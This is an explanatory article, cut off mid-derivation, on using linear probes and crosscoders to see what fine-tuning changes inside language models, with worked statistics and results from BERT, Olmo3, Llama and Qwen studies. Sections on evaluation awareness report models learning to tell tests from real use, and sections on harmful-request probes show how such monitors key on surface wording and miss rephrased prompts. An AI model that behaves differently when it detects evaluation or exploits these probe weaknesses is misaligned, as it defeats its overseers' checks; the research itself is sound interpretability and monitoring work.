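# Linear probes and crosscoders as ways to see what fine-tuning changes inside a language model

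## What probes and crosscoders measure, and what it means for fine-tuning to change a feature

Model diffing is the study of how two related neural networks differ internally. Usually one is a base model, a language model trained to continue text, and the other is the same model after fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training that gets it to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests or reason at length. Model diffing looks for changes in the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, whereas tests of behaviour show changes in the answers themselves.

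A linear probe is a small classifier that uses a network's internal state to predict one property chosen by the researcher in advance, such as whether a request is harmful. A crosscoder is a single dictionary of features learned from both the original and fine-tuned models, without a preset list of properties.

The problem of model diffing is older than crosscoders. OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks, formulated it in 2018. An early public description appeared in evhub's (2019) post on the thinking of the team's leader, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which describes model diffing as a way to follow a model through training in terms of high-level concepts that a human overseer can inspect. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) then popularised the term in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from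 the AI company Anthropic. They compare model diffing to software review, in which a programmer checking an update reads only the lines that changed. The comparison holds for language models only if fine-tuning changes little outside a small part of the model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues hope this is the case, but it has to be tested empirically.

### Activations, the residual stream and fine-tuning

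A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries.

Most probes and crosscoders use activations from the residual stream, the running sum that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding (its initial vector), and each layer takes a linear projection of the sum so far, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. They also point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes. The model would behave exactly the same if the whole space were rotated and every weight matrix were rotated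 to match. There is therefore no special reason for any single entry of the vector to mean anything, so researchers look for meaning in directions, which are particular mixtures of all the entries.

That freedom to rotate would make it hard to compare two models trained separately from scratch. It is less of a problem with fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. It therefore makes sense to subtract one model's activations from the other's or to take the angle between two directions. But a few entries of the residual stream can have very large values and dominate a raw angle, so Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing them.

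Fine-tuning comes in several forms:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses prompts with target answers. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens of each target answer become more probable.
- **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward model to such comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model: it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.
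- **Distillation** trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning. The training step is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and what differs is who wrote the answers.

### Concepts as directions

Both tools depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. As *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts, the step from "women" to "men" is roughly the same vector as the step from "queen" to "king", so that one direction seems to stand for gender. Written out, the hypothesis is that the activation h on an input x is approximately a weighted sum:

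h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + f_d(x)·w_d

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁(x) is its value, or how strongly the feature is present on that input. Researchers say a feature "fires" when its value is above zero.

Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, distinguish a weak form of the claim that models represent features linearly, on which some features are linear, from a strong form, on which all of them are. They find much better support for the weak form. One counterexample to the strong form is that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A linear probe tests whether a linear readout can recover a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the network stores the feature linearly, two ideas that people tend to confuse.

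The number d of features can exceed the number of dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can use many more if they overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up whatever is active along the directions that overlap with it. If each feature fires rarely, interference is also rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks and left open how far the result applies to real ones.

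Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple example in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, encodes two on-off features. h is 1 when only the first feature is on and −1 when only the second is. It is 0 when both or neither are on, but rare features are almost never on together. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately therefore recovers both features almost perfectly, but the best linear prediction of either feature explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score does not show that a feature is absent.

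The conclusion is right, but the example needs a caveat when the probe is a classifier, because a classifier only has to rank inputs, not predict a value. If each feature is on 5% of the time, ranking inputs by h puts an input with the first feature above one without it about 98% of the time, counting ties as half. A linear classifier fails when a concept pushes h away from zero equally often in both directions. No single cut-off on h then separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, and ranking by h does no better than chance.

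### The linear probe and its scores

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer without changing the network. They suggest thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in the network. Each one measures whether a linear classifier can extract information about some factor at that point.

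For a language model the recipe goes like this. Collect labelled inputs, often a few hundred; record the activation x for each at one layer; fit a weight vector w and an offset b, usually by logistic regression. The score of a new input is

w·x + b

and the classifier says "harmful", for example, when the score is above zero. Geometrically, w·x + b = 0 is a flat boundary through activation space, and the score is the signed distance from it, multiplied by the length of w. If fine-tuning moves an activation at right angles to w, the score does not move at all. A great deal can therefore change inside a model without any effect on a given probe.

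There is a simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of the examples that have the property, average those of the examples that lack it, and subtract:

concept direction = mean(x with the property) − mean(x without it)

The concept direction can differ from a fitted w. Logistic regression can produce a w that tilts away from the line between the two means if the activations vary a lot along that line for unrelated reasons. A difference of means misses any property that changes the spread of the activations but not their average.

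Two numbers summarise how well scores separate the classes. The AUC is the probability that a random example with the property scores above a random one without it: 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The class separation d' is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes, in units of their spread. If both classes have bell-shaped (Gaussian) scores with the same spread σ, one number gives the other. Take one score from each class and subtract. The difference is again Gaussian, with mean d'σ and spread σ√2, so the probability that it is above zero is

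AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A d' of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, a d' of 2 gives 0.92 and a d' of 3 gives 0.98. The last step of d' buys far less AUC than the one before it, so a probe near the top of the scale can lose a good deal of separation while its AUC hardly drops.

AUC also stays the same when all scores are shifted or stretched by the same amount. If fine-tuning adds 5 to every score, the AUC doesn't change, but a monitor that flags scores above zero now flags nearly every input.

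The two basic designs for comparing two models are a refitted probe, trained afresh on the fine-tuned model's activations, and a transferred probe, trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. A refitted probe can find the property wherever it now lies, but a transferred probe succeeds only if enough of the property still lies along the old w.

Neither design shows that the network learned anything about the property from training. Even the random layers of an untrained network can make classes easier to separate, as Alain and Bengio saw with handwritten digits.

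### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A probe needs labels, so it can only test for properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find feature directions without labels. It is a small network that reconstructs one model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Each entry, called a latent, has a value, which is zero on most inputs, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it contributes to the sum when it is active. Researchers look at the inputs on which a latent is active and try to describe what they have in common. A latent is a candidate for a feature the model uses, but good reconstruction does not prove that it matches one.

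A crosscoder extends this to several sets of activations. Lindsey and colleagues designed it to follow features across the layers of one model, then applied it to two models processing the same text. The crosscoder combines the two models' activations to compute one value for each latent, then uses those values to reconstruct each model's activation separately. Each latent therefore has one shared value and two decoder vectors, one for each model. If a latent's vector is long for the fine-tuned model and close to zero for the base model, the latent may be something that fine-tuning added. If both vectors are long, the models share the latent, and the angle between the vectors shows whether they represent it along the same direction. The lengths are only initial evidence, because the crosscoder's training procedure can produce latents that look specific to one model when they are not.

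### How a feature can differ between two models

In the weighted sum above, a feature contributes its value times its direction, f(x)·w, to the activation at a given layer. Fine-tuning can alter the value, the direction, or what later layers do with the result:

- The feature **appears**: it fires on some inputs in the fine-tuned model and on none in the base model.
- It **vanishes**, which is the reverse.
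- It **strengthens**: it fires on the same inputs but contributes a longer vector.
- It **weakens**, and contributes a shorter one.
- It **turns**: it fires on the same inputs, but w points in a new direction.
- It **fires on different inputs**: w stays where it was and f(x) changes.
- It **stays the same and later layers use it differently**: neither f(x) nor w changes at this layer, but the weights further on do.

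Real cases will mix these kinds of change, and the boundaries between them depend on when we count a feature in one model as the same feature in the other. If a direction turns by 90 degrees, we could say that one feature turned, or that one vanished and another appeared. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same if it fires on the same inputs, so it can represent this case as one shared latent with two different decoder vectors, while a method that identifies features by direction would count two features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

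The term "feature drift" can be confusing because Lindsey and colleagues use it for a direction that changes from layer to layer, while other researchers, whose work Tsatsos summarises, use it for features that fire in different patterns after fine-tuning.

Strengthening is easy to confuse with better separation. If a feature's contribution and the spread of the scores both double, d' and AUC stay the same. AUC can also rise without any change in the feature if fine-tuning reduces unrelated variation along w.

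If fine-tuning changes only how later layers use a feature, the activations at the layer under study are identical in the original and fine-tuned models, so neither a probe nor a crosscoder at that layer can detect the change.

### Three claims inside "a causal change"

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Afterwards the model refuses more, and a probe for harmful requests separates the classes better than it did in the base model. It is tempting to say that the training caused a change in the model's representation of harm. That sentence can mean any of three things:

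1. The two models' activations differ.
2. The fine-tuning data caused the difference.
3. The difference causes the new behaviour.

A probe alone gives evidence only about whether activations differ for one concept at one layer, and only as far as a linear classifier can detect that concept. A crosscoder covers many more candidate features, but alone it also gives evidence only about differences in activations.

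The fine-tuned model began as an exact copy of the base model, so the training must have caused any difference between them. To support the claim about the data, the developer also has to show which part of the training sharpened the separation. Perhaps the refusals did, but any few thousand chat-style conversations, or any training at that learning rate, might have done the same. To find out, the developer needs a control fine-tune with the same base model, number of steps and format, but with the harmful requests and refusals replaced by something neutral. If the separation improves just as much in the control, the refusals were not the reason.

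An easier check is to compare the change in a concept's direction with changes in directions for unrelated labels. Tsatsos measures how far the direction for harmful requests turns under distillation and finds that 38 directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turn by comparable amounts. This comparison shows whether the change is specific to the concept. It does not vary the training data, so it cannot show what effect a different dataset would have had.

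Testing the claim about behaviour requires an intervention, because a model can carry information that it never uses. Activation patching, for example, replaces a model's activations at chosen positions and layers with those from another run or another model. Researchers can patch the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model to see whether it starts to refuse, and patch the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model to see whether it stops. Deleting or amplifying a direction within the fine-tuned model is a weaker test of this claim. It can show that the direction matters for refusal in that model, but the direction may have mattered just as much before fine-tuning, in which case the change in it does not explain the change in behaviour.

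Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale that also separates a feature's presence from its use. The first level is that an activation carries some information about the feature, and the second is that a decoder of a stated kind can recover it to a stated accuracy. The third is that the feature's actual direction has been recovered, and the fourth is that replacing the activation with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. Only the top two levels concern how the network works. The fifth is that the feature has a causal effect on behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth is that an account of the feature predicts the outcome of new interventions. A successful probe supports the first two levels. The scale grades what researchers know about a feature in a network as it stands, so even a claim at the highest level does not establish whether the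 refusals in the training data put the feature there.

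## Fitting a new probe to each model and comparing accuracy

The simplest way to study fine-tuning with probes is to compare the base model's probe with a refitted probe on the fine-tuned model. Take the developer from the refusal example, who has a few hundred requests labelled harmful or harmless. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the same requests through both models.
2. Record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the prompt.
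3. Divide the requests into a training set and a test set, with the same division for both models.
4. Fit a probe to each model's training activations. Both fits should use the same method to choose the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small.
5. Score each probe on the test requests.
6. Repeat for every layer and compare the two curves.

Researchers often report a probe's accuracy only at its best layer. If they pick that layer by test accuracy, the reported score is too high, because the highest of thirty or so noisy scores is partly luck. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, exclude one of their older plots for this reason. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set avoids the problem.

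### When accuracy and the representation come apart

Suppose the base model's average scores for harmful and harmless requests are 2 units apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Then d' is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. After fine-tuning, the averages are still 2 apart, but each class has a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because the topic or tone of a request now also moves activations along the probe's direction. d' drops to 2/1.5 = 1.33 and the AUC to 0.83. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, accuracy falls from 84% to 75%. Harmfulness still shifts the activation as far as it did before, but a plot of these scores would make it look as if the model had lost part of its representation of harm.

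A researcher can catch this by reporting the gap and the spread separately, with both models' activations in the same units. Accuracy also drops only if the probe can't remove the extra variation. If the same variation appears along another direction, a refitted probe can subtract it and recover its accuracy.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose fine-tuning turns every activation x into

y = Ax

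where A is an invertible matrix, one that can rotate, stretch and shear the space but doesn't flatten any direction to nothing. If the base model's probe has weights w and offset b, give the new probe the weights w' = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and the same offset. Then

w'·y + b = w·A⁻¹Ax + b = w·x + b

and every request gets exactly the score it had before. A could turn the harm direction by 90 degrees, or shrink it to a hundredth of its length, and refitted probes would show no change at all. The base model's probe applied unchanged, as in Tsatsos's transfer study, can react to such a map.

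This only works for a probe that is free to find w', which the difference of means is not. Suppose harm shifts the first coordinate of the activation by 2, and the first two coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Fine-tuning adds three times the second coordinate to the first. The difference between the class means still points along the first coordinate, but that coordinate now has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the AUC of the concept direction falls from 0.92 to 0.67. A fitted classifier can subtract three times the second coordinate and bring the AUC back to 0.92.

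A standard correction multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This restores the invariance if there is enough data to estimate that matrix. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the raw difference to trace circuits and the corrected one, computed within the top 200 principal components, to measure accuracy. Regularised logistic regression is less invariant than the corrected version but more than the raw one, because if A shrinks the harm direction to a hundredth of its length, w' has to be a hundred times longer, and the penalty discourages that.

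Comparing accuracy can also miss changes when the probes are already almost perfect. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) followed probes for 164 concepts through a model's pretraining. The median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end. At every trained checkpoint, around 146 of the 164 concepts scored 0.99 or above, which leaves almost nothing to compare. The probes' margin, a continuous measure of how widely they separate the classes, kept changing: its median rose from 13.8 to 16.5, then fell to 14.8. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the base model's probe for an easy concept may already be at maximum accuracy before fine-tuning.

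### Early results on BERT

Much of the early work with this design used BERT, a text encoder Google released in 2018. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer version on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset, 433,000 sentence pairs), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD, over 100,000 questions), and dependency parsing, which maps the grammatical links between words. They then trained new probes for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, and compared their F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The probes were shallow neural networks, so they could pick up more than a linear probe can.

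Of the 24 changes in F1, 16 were smaller than one point. The largest loss was 2.9 points, on semantic roles (who did what to whom) after training on SQuAD. The largest gain was 4.35 points, on labelling phrases after training on dependency parsing. Merchant and colleagues call all the effects small and comparable to the ±0.7-point variation between fine-tuning runs that differ only in random seed. That's fair for most of them, but the 4.35-point gain is about six times that variation. One would also expect a gain there, because parsing is a task about syntax.

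They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't make BERT forget its linguistic knowledge. The probes support this, but they don't show that the activations stayed the same, and a second method, representational similarity analysis, showed that they had changed. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens in a set (5,000 tokens here) within each model, then correlates the two sets of similarities. The fine-tuned model differed from the original mainly in the top layers after training on MNLI or SQuAD, and from about layer 5 upwards after training on parsing. Rotating the activations preserves cosine similarities, but shearing or unevenly stretching them generally doesn't, so this method can detect some of the linear maps that refitted probes miss.

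*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) extended the comparison to properties of whole sentences and to RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT. It examined how the change in probing accuracy depends on the architecture and on the pairing of fine-tuning task with probing task. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) reported that new probes for word meaning were slightly but consistently more accurate after BERT was fine-tuned on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset.

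### Following a concept through post-training

The models in the BERT studies were fine-tuned for one narrow task at a time. Chat models go through several stages of post-training, and some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can look for the stage where a probe's score changes.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They fitted a new probe to each of four checkpoints of the open model Olmo3, in its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model after DPO, and the final reasoning model, Think. At each checkpoint and layer, they computed a concept direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair pose the same task, but one has a framing such as "You are talking to a real user:"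 and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then used the direction to separate 100 WildChat prompts, written by real users, from 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten resampled test sets.

The base models already separated benchmark prompts from real ones at some layers. The AUC rose at SFT and stayed roughly level afterwards. The directions at SFT, DPO and Think were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but their cosine similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger (angles of about 44 and 34 degrees). At several layers the AUC fell below 0.5, which means the direction tended to rank benchmark prompts as more like real use than the real prompts.

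By this measure, most of the change happened during SFT, but behaviour kept changing after the direction had settled. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs in which a judge model detected any evaluation awareness rose from 3.8% at DPO to 6.1% at Think. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter Think model expressed this awareness in words.

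Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar jump for a different kind of information. In their task, the prompt lists several entities paired with words, followed by distractor tokens, and the model must then name the word paired with one of the entities. In OLMo-2-7B, a probe for the correct word scored 0.787 on the base model and 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. The model itself made 194 errors in 400 trials before SFT, 58 after it, and still 48 at the end of post-training.

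Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed a model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, where the refitted probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792. I would put less weight on this result because another part of the paper reports no detected trend for refitted probes on the same run, and they list several gaps in the public data and code behind their post-training results.

### What a probe can pick up besides the concept

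A high score shows that a classifier can separate two sets of inputs, but the sets usually differ in more than the concept. WildChat and MASK prompts differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that their direction is unlikely to depend on these differences, because the prompts in each of the 16 pairs used to find it differ only in framing. This is a good argument about how they found the direction, but they computed the AUC on the unmatched prompts, and the direction may overlap with directions for format.

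*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates context from format by using prompts that look like a benchmark but come from a deployment setting. A probe trained in the usual way labelled over 94% of these prompts as evaluation at every layer. Paired training, which prevents format from predicting the label, produced a probe that classified prompts by context instead.

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Where Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, they compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. For part-of-speech tagging, a control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might become an adverb wherever it occurs, and relabels the whole corpus accordingly. A new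 probe then tries to learn these labels. Its accuracy shows how far a probe can get without any grammar, and the difference is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes turned out to be more selective than multi-layer ones on part-of-speech tagging, at similar accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. One of its probes scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. It may have scored so well on random tags because the activations make each word easy to identify. This matters when comparing two models, because if fine-tuning makes words harder to identify, selectivity goes up even if the grammatical information in the activations hasn't changed.

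Random word tags don't suit labels that belong to whole prompts, so the control has to target whatever shortcut seems likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states produce it more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

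Another common control is a random direction. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, got an AUC of 0.816 from a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 0.517 from random directions. Heidari and colleagues also got about 0.5 from random directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average AUC over all directions is 0.5 whatever the data. If one direction gives 0.8, the opposite direction gives 0.2. The relevant measure is how far individual directions stray from 0.5. In Heidari and colleagues' test they stayed close, so it isn't true that almost any direction would separate the prompts. The probe's direction could still be tracking length or format.

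A text-only baseline tests that more directly because it tries to predict the label without the model. Nguyen and colleagues got an AUC of 0.584 from prompt length and 0.598 from counting special characters, both well below their probe's. A classifier with access to all the words is a much stronger baseline.

### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes for malicious requests with a word-counting baseline. They trained the probes, mainly support vector machines, on the last token's activation at the last layer of seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined a benign dataset, such as the everyday instructions in Alpaca, with a malicious one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.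 But a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of task, mostly above 95%.

The probes did very poorly on new datasets, flagging between 0% and 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. A badly placed cut-off could explain some of this, since all the scores on a new dataset may be shifted, but it can't explain everything. One probe on Gemma-3-27b flagged a smaller share of HarmBench (16.5%) than of Dolly (20.8%), a collection of harmless instructions.

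To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these cleaned prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, most of the false alarms went away. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the probes flagged, calculated from the accuracies Wang and colleagues report for probes trained with Alpaca.

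| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes also reacted to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, like "How to kill a Python process". Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the cleaned prompts in much the same way as the support vector machine. Changing the layer didn't help with new datasets. On the familiar datasets, activations from just after the embedding, where the model has done very little processing, already gave 94% to 98% accuracy.

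Wang and colleagues also trained separate probes on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Accuracy on familiar datasets was between 99.2% and 99.6% for all six versions. On AdvBench, which the probes had not trained on, accuracy went from 33.1% to 34.2% for Gemma, from 46.7% to 41.7% for Llama and from 45.7% to 43.4% for Qwen. The paper describes the instruction-tuned models as marginally better on new data, but in its results this is true only for Gemma. Because these probes depend so much on phrasing, comparing their accuracy provides very little evidence about whether instruction tuning changed how the models represent harm, even though the results on familiar datasets alone might suggest that it didn't.

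Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that superficial pattern-learning is inherent to probing, which goes further than their evidence. When they asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, so the information must be available somewhere inside them. The probes could fit their training data without using it, because phrasing and harmful content always occurred together there. Adding cleaned prompts to that data as harmless examples would remove this shortcut, and the paired training for evaluation awareness suggests this kind of fix can work.

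### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

A text-only baseline is the same for both models because the text is the same. It shows how accurate both probes could be using surface features alone, but it can't explain a difference in accuracy between them. Explaining that difference requires controls for what else changed along with the concept.

Some of the difference in accuracy could come from the chat template, the special tokens that mark whose turn it is in a conversation. If only the fine-tuned model gets the template, the two probes are compared on different inputs. If both models get it, the base model has to process tokens that may have been rare in its training data. It's therefore best to run both models with and without the template, and to record activations within the request as well as at the last token. Heidari and colleagues take the last token after applying the chat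 template. Models normally learn to use the template during SFT, so part of the rise they found at SFT could come from the model learning to gather information at that position.

A difference in accuracy between two models' probes can be noise. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) trains each probe five times from different starting weights and reports the mean and the spread, which makes sense because its probes are small neural networks. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution whatever the starting weights, so the spread has to be measured by varying the training examples instead. The test set also adds noise. With 200 test prompts and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a rise to 92%, or four more correct prompts, could be chance.

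Fine-tuning can also leave a trace of its data. Krasheninnikov (2026), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn. Probes could then distinguish material in the first dataset from material in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for entities not used to train the probes. If a developer's harmful requests resemble the fine-tuning data and the harmless ones don't, a refitted probe could become more accurate by detecting how recently the model was trained on similar material. The harmful and harmless test requests should therefore be about equally similar to the fine-tuning data.

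None of these controls shows which part of the training caused a change. That takes a matched control fine-tune, like the one in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026). The task is to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Laubrock fine-tuned on two versions of the same data, one with 2,000 extra correctly labelled news texts. The extra texts improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages. On chat messages, they reversed the answers, so that the model rated human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones. Probes fitted to the tokens of the texts themselves hardly changed.

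## Applying one model's probe to the other

To transfer a probe, a researcher fits its weights w and bias b on the base model's activations, then uses the same w·x + b to score the fine-tuned model's activations for the same prompts at the same layer. If the probe standardises its inputs, it keeps the base model's means and standard deviations too. Because all these values are fixed, the transferred probe cannot adjust to changes from fine-tuning, as a refitted probe can. A probe refitted on the fine-tuned model therefore serves as the reference, showing how well a linear probe can separate the classes in that model's activations.

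A different test is to compute the concept direction in each model and report the angle between the two. Suppose the base model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests are 2 units apart along the first coordinate, with a spread of 1 in every direction. Fine-tuning keeps that gap and adds a gap of 1.15 units along the second coordinate. The concept direction goes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), a turn of 30 degrees. But the old probe uses only the first coordinate, where the gap is unchanged, so its AUC stays at 0.92. A refitted probe can use both gaps and gets 0.95.

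The transferred probe's AUC can also fall when the angle is zero. For example, if the gap along the first coordinate shrinks from 2 to 1, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

In the first case, the new gap is at right angles to the old probe's weights, so it has no effect on the scores. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) defines the probe-invisible subspace as the set of movements that leave the score of every probe in a collection unchanged. For a single probe on Llama-3.1-8B, that subspace has 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. Most of the ways a concept direction could turn therefore involve a lot of movement that does not change the probe's score.

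### Harmful-request probes on eight successors

Tsatsos ran both tests on four model families. Each family had a base model, the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it, and the chat model that the base model's developer released. The probe was a logistic regression on one layer's residual stream, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. All models got the prompts as raw text, without a chat template, so every model in a family processed identical tokens.

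The training prompts came from XSTest, a test of whether chat models refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones that use similar words, so that a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, rotating through all of them. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups.

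The table shows the average AUC over the eight test groups. The last column shows the AUC expected from the rotation alone, calculated from the successor's own probe and the angle using the formula derived below.

| Base model | Successor | Angle | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Predicted from angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.83 |
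| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.94 |

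The directions turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the transferred probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos calls this similar observed accuracy and does not claim equivalence. The 95% intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow because any two rounds of testing share six of their seven training groups.

A second set of prompts doesn't have that problem. It comes from OR-Bench, another benchmark for excessive refusal, and contains 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. For transferred probes trained only on XSTest, AUC on this set changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The only clear loss was for the distilled 32B model (−0.015).

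Unchanged AUC is informative only if the activations changed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried models trained from these base models with reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', so the probes were expected to keep working. The distilled models are a meaningful test because their activations had average similarities of 0.79 to 0.96.

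### How much separation a rotation should cost

Tsatsos derives a prediction from a simple picture. Suppose that in the successor, each class forms a round Gaussian cloud with spread σ in every direction, and that the cloud centres are a distance D apart. The successor's own probe lies along the line between the centres, so its class separation is

d'(own) = D/σ

The base model's probe is at an angle θ to that line. Projecting the centres onto the probe's direction shrinks the distance between them to D cos θ, while the spread of a round cloud is σ in any direction. This gives

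d'(transferred) = D cos θ/σ = cos θ · d'(own)

The transferred probe should therefore keep a share cos θ of the separation. Since AUC = Φ(d'/√2), the same prediction in terms of AUC is

AUC(transferred) = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUC(own)))

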